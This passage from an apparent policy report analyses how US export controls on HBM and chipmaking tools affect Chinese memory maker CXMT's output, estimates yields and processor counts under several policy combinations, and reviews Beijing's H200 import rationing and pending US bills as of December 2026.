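Wang's two estimates show how this kind of comparison can mislead. Wang's figure for CXMT's lag fell by several years between December 2024 and April 2025, while Washington was tightening the tool limits. But Wang measured the gap differently the second time and had new information: a Korean brokerage had published CXMT's HBM3E plans, and TechInsights had confirmed that CXMT could make DDR5 on a 1z process. The drop therefore doesn't show that the tighter controls sped CXMT up.

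The controls on AI chips kept changing too. Wang calculated in March 2025 that Nvidia was on course to ship about 1.4 million H20s that year. In April the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, which Wang did not expect Nvidia to get. By February 2026, according to AI Frontiers, the government had decided to let China buy the faster H200. Each decision changed how many Chinese processors China's AI companies wanted, and therefore how much Chinese HBM they wanted, without any change in the memory controls.

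A useful test would compare one forecaster's dates for the same milestone just before and just after a new memory rule, with little else changing in between. Nobody seems to have published such a pair of forecasts. The alternative is to estimate CXMT's output, work out how much each control probably changes it, and combine the results.

### From wafers to AI processors

Wang and colleagues estimate CXMT's HBM capacity at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Averaging the monthly capacity at the start and end of each year and multiplying by 12 gives production of roughly 210,000 wafers in 2026, 510,000 in 2027 and 930,000 in 2028.

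An HBM3E stack contains eight DRAM dies in its 24-gigabyte version and twelve in its 36-gigabyte version, according to Tom's Hardware. CXMT has not disclosed how many HBM dies it gets from a wafer, so the number used here is an assumption. If each die measures about 120 square millimetres, a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 530 whole dies, or around 500 after allowing for the gaps where the saw cuts. If the dies were a fifth larger, all the results below would fall by about a sixth.

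At the yields that Wang and colleagues model for eight-layer HBM3 (35% for the dies and 70% for stacking), one wafer works out as follows:

- 175 of the 500 dies pass.
- Those dies are enough for about 22 stacks.
- About 15 of the stacks work.
- At eight stacks each, as in Huawei's Ascend 910C, 15 stacks equip almost two processors.
- If 30% of processors fail after packaging, as AI Frontiers assumes, about 1.3 working processors remain.

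The same wafer would supply about 3.8 processors at an overall memory yield of 70%, the usual estimate for SK Hynix, though 장 points out that neither SK Hynix nor Samsung publishes its HBM3E yield. The table below applies this calculation to each year, first with Wang and colleagues' yield and then with Morgan Stanley's 40%. It leaves out base dies, which would use a few per cent of the wafers if CXMT made them on the same lines.

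| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average HBM capacity, wafers per month | 17,500 | 42,500 | 77,500 |
| Working stacks at a 24.5% yield | 3.2 million | 7.8 million | 14.2 million |
| AI processors at a 24.5% yield | 280,000 | 680,000 | 1.25 million |
| Working stacks at a 40% yield | 5.3 million | 12.8 million | 23.3 million |
| AI processors at a 40% yield | 460,000 | 1.1 million | 2.0 million |

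All of these figures assume that CXMT uses its full HBM capacity all year, which it did not do in 2026. If it started 30,000 HBM wafers in November and another 30,000 in December, they would yield about 900,000 stacks at the lower yield rate, enough for 80,000 processors. Since a wafer takes months to process, CXMT would finish most of them in 2027. China's total for 2026 could be higher if a Chinese company also makes Huawei's own-brand HBM, but Huawei has not named the manufacturer.

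AI Frontiers expected much more. Its best guess in February was that Chinese companies would make about seven million "dies" in 2026, mostly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 AI processors. These figures match only if "dies" means finished stacks. At eight stacks per processor, and with 70% of processors working, seven million stacks would supply about 610,000 working processors. Seven million individual dies would make only 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for about 77,000.

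Seven million stacks would also have required 56 million good dies. Wang and colleagues' capacity figures allow for about 105 million dies in 2026, including defective ones, so CXMT would have needed an overall yield of 53% from January onwards. AI Frontiers called its estimate highly uncertain, and the real total was probably less than a seventh of it.

Morgan Stanley's estimate for 2027, enough HBM3E for about 800,000 processors, falls between the table's results for the two yields. But if CXMT's yield averaged 50%, the bottom of its target range for the second quarter, Wang and colleagues' wafer figure would be enough for about 1.4 million processors. Morgan Stanley may be allowing for a slow start, or may expect CXMT to use only about 24,000 wafers a month for HBM. Stacks of twelve layers instead of eight would also explain much of the difference, because they would reduce the 1.4 million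 to about 930,000.

### How much of China's demand CXMT can meet

CXMT's HBM would equip at most 17% (at the lower yield) or 28% (at the higher yield) of the more than four million AI chips that Morgan Stanley's figures imply for 2027. Even at the higher yield, it would equip 1.1 million processors, fewer than the 1.4 million H20s that Nvidia was on course to sell in 2025.

The true share of demand is lower still, because Chinese designers would sell more processors if they could get more memory. Some of the four million will presumably use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and others will use slower kinds of memory.

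China would need about 46 million stacks a year to equip four million working processors with eight stacks each and cover packaging failures. At a 24.5% yield, CXMT would have to devote about 249,000 wafers a month to HBM, or 71% of the total capacity that Wang and colleagues expect it to have at the end of 2026. It would need 152,000 wafers a month at a 40% yield and 87,000 at 70%. Some Chinese processors use four stacks, which would reduce all three wafer figures.

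CXMT will have plenty of wafers. According to 林, Nomura reports that CXMT aims to expand from about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to about 600,000 in 2030. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, the 100,000 HBM wafers a month planned for the end of 2028 would more than cover China's 2027 shipments. At its present yield, CXMT could cover them only by giving up most of its commodity DRAM, the source of nearly all its profit. By reducing yield, the tool control therefore increases the DRAM sales CXMT loses for each HBM stack it makes.

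Poor yield also makes CXMT's share of world output smaller than its share of capacity. Wang and colleagues expect it to have 12% of the world's HBM wafer supply in 2028, up from 1% in 2025. If CXMT's yield is 40% by then and its rivals' is 70%, it will make only about 7% of the world's working stacks.

### Three counterfactuals

The estimates below compare three situations: no memory controls, the HBM ban alone, and the HBM ban together with the tool limits, which is what happened. In all three, the US keeps its controls on AI chips and its sanctions on Huawei. Volume production begins in the first quarter in which CXMT makes a million working stacks of HBM3E, enough for almost 90,000 processors. The gap starts in mid-2024 because Samsung and SK Hynix began making HBM3E that year.

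| Estimates | No memory controls | HBM ban only | HBM ban and tool limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume production of HBM3E | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 |
| Working stacks in 2027 | 6 million | 12 million | 8 million |
| AI processors equipped in 2027 | 500,000 | 1 million | 700,000 |
| Gap to the leaders in HBM3E | 2.5 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Assumption that decides the result | Beijing and Huawei keep the programme going, but CXMT gives HBM half as many wafers | Missing tools cost CXMT a year and a third of its potential output | CXMT reaches the capacity that Wang and colleagues expect |

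**HBM ban and tool limits.** At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would make about 1.4 million working stacks a quarter, even at the lower yield. It could therefore reach a million early in 2027, but the second quarter is more likely because it began production only in November and its Shanghai packaging plant is already a year behind the date DIGITIMES reported. 快科技 puts China's lag in HBM3E at about two years. This estimate is shorter than the three years in the table mainly because 快科技 counts to the start of production in November 2026, before CXMT was producing in volume.

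In the **HBM ban only** case, CXMT has the same captive customers but can also buy and service any machine it wants. The tool limits probably delayed HBM3E by six to eighteen months. CXMT missed Wang's HBM3 date by at least six months after losing its American engineers, though its inexperience must explain part of that. YMTC was delayed by about two years, but the delay for CXMT was probably shorter because it was never on the Entity List. The table uses twelve months.

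The table's output figures rest on the earlier assumption that missing tools and servicing explain half of CXMT's shortfall in front-end yield, so full access to tools would give it 50% more stacks from the same wafers. If inexperience explains the whole shortfall, the tool limits have not reduced CXMT's yield, and it would make 8 million stacks with or without them.

Without any memory controls, CXMT would have good tools, but most of its customers could buy Samsung's HBM instead. The HBM ban probably brought volume production forward by up to a year, and the table uses six months. It may have made no difference, because CXMT was already developing HBM3E in 2024 and its largest customers had stockpiled enough foreign memory to last into 2026. The effect also depends on CXMT's yield, which had to reach 35% to break even against foreign competition in the earlier pricing example. At Morgan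 Stanley's estimate of 40%, CXMT could have launched at about the same time without the ban, but at Nomura's 25% it would probably have waited until well into 2027.

Without the controls, CXMT might have waited much longer to make HBM, because commodity DRAM is so profitable. If it had followed prices alone, it could have held off until the memory shortage ended, perhaps in 2028 or later. The controls would then have sped up Chinese HBM by more than a year, which is outside the range given at the start of this section. The main reason to doubt this is that Beijing and Huawei had committed to Chinese HBM in 2023, before any general ban, and the state could have pressed CXMT to supply it. If Beijing would instead have lost interest while Samsung's memory was freely available, then the controls accelerated China's HBM.

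With the middle values, the tool limits delay CXMT by twelve months and the ban speeds it up by six, for a net delay of six months. If the tool limits delay it by only six months and the ban speeds it up by twelve, CXMT is six months ahead of where it would have been. If the tool limits delay it by eighteen months and the ban doesn't speed it up at all, it is eighteen months behind.

The effect on CXMT's output in 2027 is even less certain, and the controls may raise it. Without them, CXMT would have better tools and need only two-thirds as many wafers to make the same number of stacks. The controls therefore reduce its 2027 output only if it would otherwise have used more than about 28,000 wafers a month for HBM. At the table's assumed figure of about 21,000, the controls raise CXMT's output by a third even though they delay its start. Chinese AI companies would still have more memory without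 the controls, because they could also buy foreign stacks.

The net delay probably grows in later generations, because CXMT relies less on assured buyers as its yields improve and needs the tools it cannot buy more as DRAM cells shrink. If the tool limits lengthen the time CXMT takes to reach each new generation from 24 months to 30, its gap with the leaders grows from three years at HBM3E to four at HBM4E. Without memory controls, CXMT could buy EUV machines, and if it then kept pace with the leaders, its gap would stay at two and a half years. The net delay would therefore grow from six months at HBM3E to about eighteen months at HBM4E, unless 4F² memory lets CXMT do without EUV or the leaders slow down.

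## Whether selling HBM to China would slow its own production

If the HBM ban brought Chinese production of HBM3E forward by about six months, lifting the ban might slow China's production of later generations. But foreign companies would have to sell China a lot of HBM to take customers from CXMT, and that would probably let Chinese companies build more AI processors than they could under the ban. Tighter limits on chipmaking tools would slow CXMT without that side effect.

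### The case for selling

US officials have made a version of this argument for finished AI chips. In July 2025, as Washington prepared to let Nvidia sell its H20 in China again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". The next month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not want Huawei's technology to become the standard in emerging markets (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). AI Frontiers thinks the wish to counter Huawei also partly explains why Washington later allowed sales of the faster H200.

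If Chinese chip designers could buy Samsung's HBM3E at the ordinary price, CXMT would lose its guaranteed buyers and would probably switch its HBM wafers back to commodity DRAM.

Commodity DRAM is now so profitable that CXMT would need little incentive to make it instead of HBM. In the earlier pricing example, CXMT spends $280 on each working HBM stack at a 25% yield and can sell it for about $200 if foreign HBM is available. At its third-quarter gross margin of almost 90%, CXMT could spend the same $280 making commodity DRAM and sell it for nearly $2,700.

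The ban lets CXMT charge far more for HBM. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Shenzhen broker who said a unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. With a 20% discount for lower speed, CXMT's stack would sell for $3,200 and earn more than commodity DRAM even at a 25% yield. However, the costs in this example are invented, and few chip designers could pay the broker's price in volume. At that price, eight stacks would cost $32,000, nearly as much as Huawei charges for an Ascend 950DT. Even so, the ban may well determine whether CXMT is better off using its wafers for HBM than for commodity DRAM.

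### Four combinations of policy

The table compares what would have happened if the US had allowed or banned each kind of sale since December 2024. In every case, the US keeps its controls on AI chips and its sanctions on Huawei.

| | Tool sales allowed | Tool sales banned |
|---|---|---|
| **HBM sales allowed** | Demand for Chinese HBM: weak, mostly from Huawei and the state. Ability to make it: good. CXMT's volume production: late 2026, with 6 million stacks in 2027. Chinese AI processors built meanwhile: many, mostly with foreign HBM. | Demand for Chinese HBM: weak. Ability to make it: poor. CXMT's volume production: late 2027, with 2 million stacks that year. Chinese AI processors built meanwhile: many, nearly all with foreign HBM. |
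| **HBM sales banned** | Demand for Chinese HBM: strong. Ability to make it: good. CXMT's volume production: mid-2026, with 12 million stacks in 2027. Chinese AI processors built meanwhile: few at first, then rising quickly. | Demand for Chinese HBM: strong. Ability to make it: poor. CXMT's volume production: mid-2027, with 8 million stacks that year. Chinese AI processors built meanwhile: few, and for longer. |

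Three of these cases use the estimates given earlier. The fourth, in which the US sells HBM but bans tools, takes CXMT's late-2026 date without any memory controls and adds the twelve-month delay from missing tools. The date could easily be later, because CXMT would lose money on each stack while its yield was low.

Banning HBM sales to China while selling it the tools to make HBM would spur CXMT's HBM production most. Chinese chip designers would have no other lawful supplier, and CXMT could buy the machines to serve them. If Washington allowed sales of both, CXMT would earn more by using the machines for DDR5. If it banned both, CXMT would still have eager customers, but without the machines it would waste most of its dies.

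Actual US policy lies between the two lower cells, because Dutch and Japanese companies may still sell CXMT many machines. Each gap in the limits on tools brings US policy closer to the combination that helps CXMT most.

Selling HBM to China while banning sales of the tools to make it would hold CXMT back most. The US did something like this from October 2022 to December 2024, though with looser limits on tools. The Chinese government still committed to producing HBM in that period. US controls on AI chips and sanctions on Huawei encouraged it to do so, and both would remain if the US lifted the HBM ban.

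### What China's request for relief shows

In August 2025 Chinese officials told experts in Washington that Beijing wanted the United States to relax its HBM controls as part of a trade deal. Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025), which relays a Financial Times story, reports that Beijing wanted this because it was concerned that the controls were making it harder for companies such as Huawei to develop their own AI chips.

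The request is good evidence that the ban was hurting China's chip designers. SemiAnalysis expected at the time that China's stockpile of foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The stockpile lasted longer than that, but a shortage followed. Patel and colleagues had predicted that HBM would limit Huawei's output in 2026, and Stan reports that by November of that year Huawei was asking some customers to find their own memory.

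The request is much weaker evidence about CXMT. Chinese officials could believe that the ban would give China a stronger memory industry by 2030 and still want Samsung's memory in 2025, because AI companies needed processors immediately. The story also rests on unnamed sources, and negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get. At most, the request suggests that Beijing cared more about Huawei's shortage than about CXMT's protected market.

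### What Beijing did with Nvidia's processors

Beijing was asking for HBM while discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, which contains HBM. Officials warned companies doing government-related work against Nvidia's chips, and regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks. Wang told Gordon that Chinese technology companies needed the chips too badly for official guidance to stop them.

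The H200 was harder to refuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found Huawei's Ascend 910C to perform 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, which is similar to the H200 but has less memory bandwidth. In January 2026 the US began to consider H200 licences case by case, and it later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Beijing responded by rationing the chips:

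- Early 2026: The Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid US chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning a cap on imports, according to CSIS.
- July: The US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was by then preparing to admit a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, and buyers had to explain how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Chinese companies had asked for more than twice as many, Zafar (2026) notes in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*.
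- August: ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
- November: About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China and did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

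An H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E, so the chips in Hong Kong hold about 3.6 million stacks, nearly half of what CXMT may produce in all of 2027. They could do the work of at least a million Ascend 910Cs. Huawei would need more than 11 million stacks to make that many, including those lost when packaging fails. Beijing kept these chips out during a severe shortage, so Wang seems to have underestimated how far it would go to block imports.

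Protecting Chinese chipmakers was probably the main reason, though Beijing also had security concerns. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of chips for training AI models without giving up on self-sufficiency. According to CSIS, Beijing had done something similar in 2024, when it reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

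If Beijing would protect CXMT in the same way, lifting the US ban would do less to weaken China's incentive to make its own HBM. But Beijing's treatment of processors is an imperfect guide to how it would treat HBM. The H200 competes with Huawei's products, whereas foreign HBM goes into them, which explains how Beijing could ask for HBM while turning away the H200. It would probably admit foreign HBM at first, then limit imports to what CXMT couldn't supply as CXMT's output grew.

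Unless Washington relaxed its separate sanctions on Huawei, the company would also have reason to stay with CXMT. Other Chinese chip designers have seen Washington ban HBM with a month's notice, and block, allow and tax the H20 within five months in 2025. Even if they could buy from Samsung again, many would want a Chinese supplier in case Washington banned the sales again.

### How much HBM it would take to slow CXMT

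Suppose foreign companies sell China 10 million stacks a year from 2027 to 2029, and these sales delay CXMT by a year, twice the six months it is estimated to have gained from the ban. CXMT's output of 8 million stacks in 2027 is the earlier estimate, and the later figures are assumptions.

| Working stacks, millions | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban kept:** CXMT | 8 | 16 | 24 | 48 |
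| **Ban lifted:** CXMT | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| **Ban lifted:** foreign HBM | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| **Ban lifted:** total | 10 | 18 | 26 | 54 |

China would end up with 6 million more stacks, enough for about 500,000 more AI processors, even though CXMT would lose half its output. The foreign stacks would also be faster.

Selling China fewer than 8 million stacks a year would leave it with less HBM in total if the sales still delayed CXMT by a year. But sales that small would hardly delay CXMT that long, because China's processors could use about 46 million stacks in 2027, and CXMT could sell everything it made alongside 5 million foreign stacks. The world memory shortage also makes small sales more likely. Lifting the ban in 2027 would therefore either give China a lot of memory or barely slow CXMT.

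Selling HBM could make sense for someone who cares mainly about China's position in the 2030s. If the sales kept CXMT a year behind and Washington then stopped them, Chinese companies would depend on a weaker supplier. But Chinese buyers would see that risk and could stockpile HBM, as they did in 2024.

The extra processors might matter less than they seem to, because Huawei is so far behind Nvidia. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028. Epoch AI also finds that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as China makes, it would not become competitive with Nvidia. So selling HBM could multiply Huawei's output without threatening Nvidia's lead. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether Washington worries more about Nvidia's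 market or about what China could do with several times as many Huawei chips.

### Rules and bills in December 2026

The ban on HBM sales remains in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that give Chinese companies large-scale remote access. That requirement does not cover HBM, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

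Congress may soon change export controls further. A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and the House could vote on it within days. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists three export-control measures in the bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H200's generation, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more chipmaking tools. Last year, Nvidia got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill with White House support. The new bills have since gained support in both parties because of anger at the company over smuggling.

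The MATCH Act matters most for Chinese HBM, and Congress has weakened it. McGuire said the new version would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict allied companies' tool sales (MATCH Act) | In the defence bill, in weakened form | It needs the cooperation of allies who oppose it, and China may retaliate |
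| Restrict tools for hybrid bonding, measuring alignment and cutting dies | Proposed by AI Frontiers in February | It would do little to HBM3E, and would give Chinese toolmakers assured buyers |
| Act harder against smuggling | Chip tracking is in the defence bill | Scarcer foreign HBM lets CXMT charge more |
| Ban sales of Blackwell chips (AI Overwatch Act) | In the defence bill | Chinese buyers would turn to Huawei, which needs Chinese HBM |
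| Sell China H200s | Allowed case by case, but Nvidia has stopped shipping | They add to China's computing power, and Beijing admits too few to undercut Huawei |
| Sell China HBM | Banned | It would help Chinese companies build many more AI processors |

AI Frontiers also proposes putting CXMT on the Entity List, an idea Washington seems to have shelved for the sake of trade talks, and announcing new rules with almost no warning. The short notice would prevent another rush like the one in December 2024, when Chinese companies bought 7 million Samsung stacks, but it would leave little time to win over the allies whose companies make the tools.

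A person quoted by the Financial Times objected to selling HBM, calling a relaxation of the controls "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). A compromise would be to allow only HBM that CXMT can already make in volume, in line with AI Frontiers' recommendation to tie controls in general to what China can produce in large quantities. This would let Samsung compete with CXMT's current product while keeping better memory out of China. But Chinese designers are short of every kind of HBM, so even older stacks would let them build more processors.

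Any tightening of the controls carries a serious risk of retaliation. In 2025 China stopped exporting rare earths, of which it supplies about 90%, and this disrupted factories in the United States and Europe. Gordon thinks this pressure probably helped persuade Washington to allow H20 sales again. Beijing objected to the three measures in July 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. But in November it extended a pause on its export limits on gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces its new chip rules.

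That threat and the allies' objections may lead Congress or the administration to weaken the MATCH Act further. If the other two measures survived intact, Chinese companies would get fewer American processors and want more Chinese ones, while CXMT could keep buying most of the tools it buys now. US policy would then be closer to the combination that most encourages Chinese HBM production.
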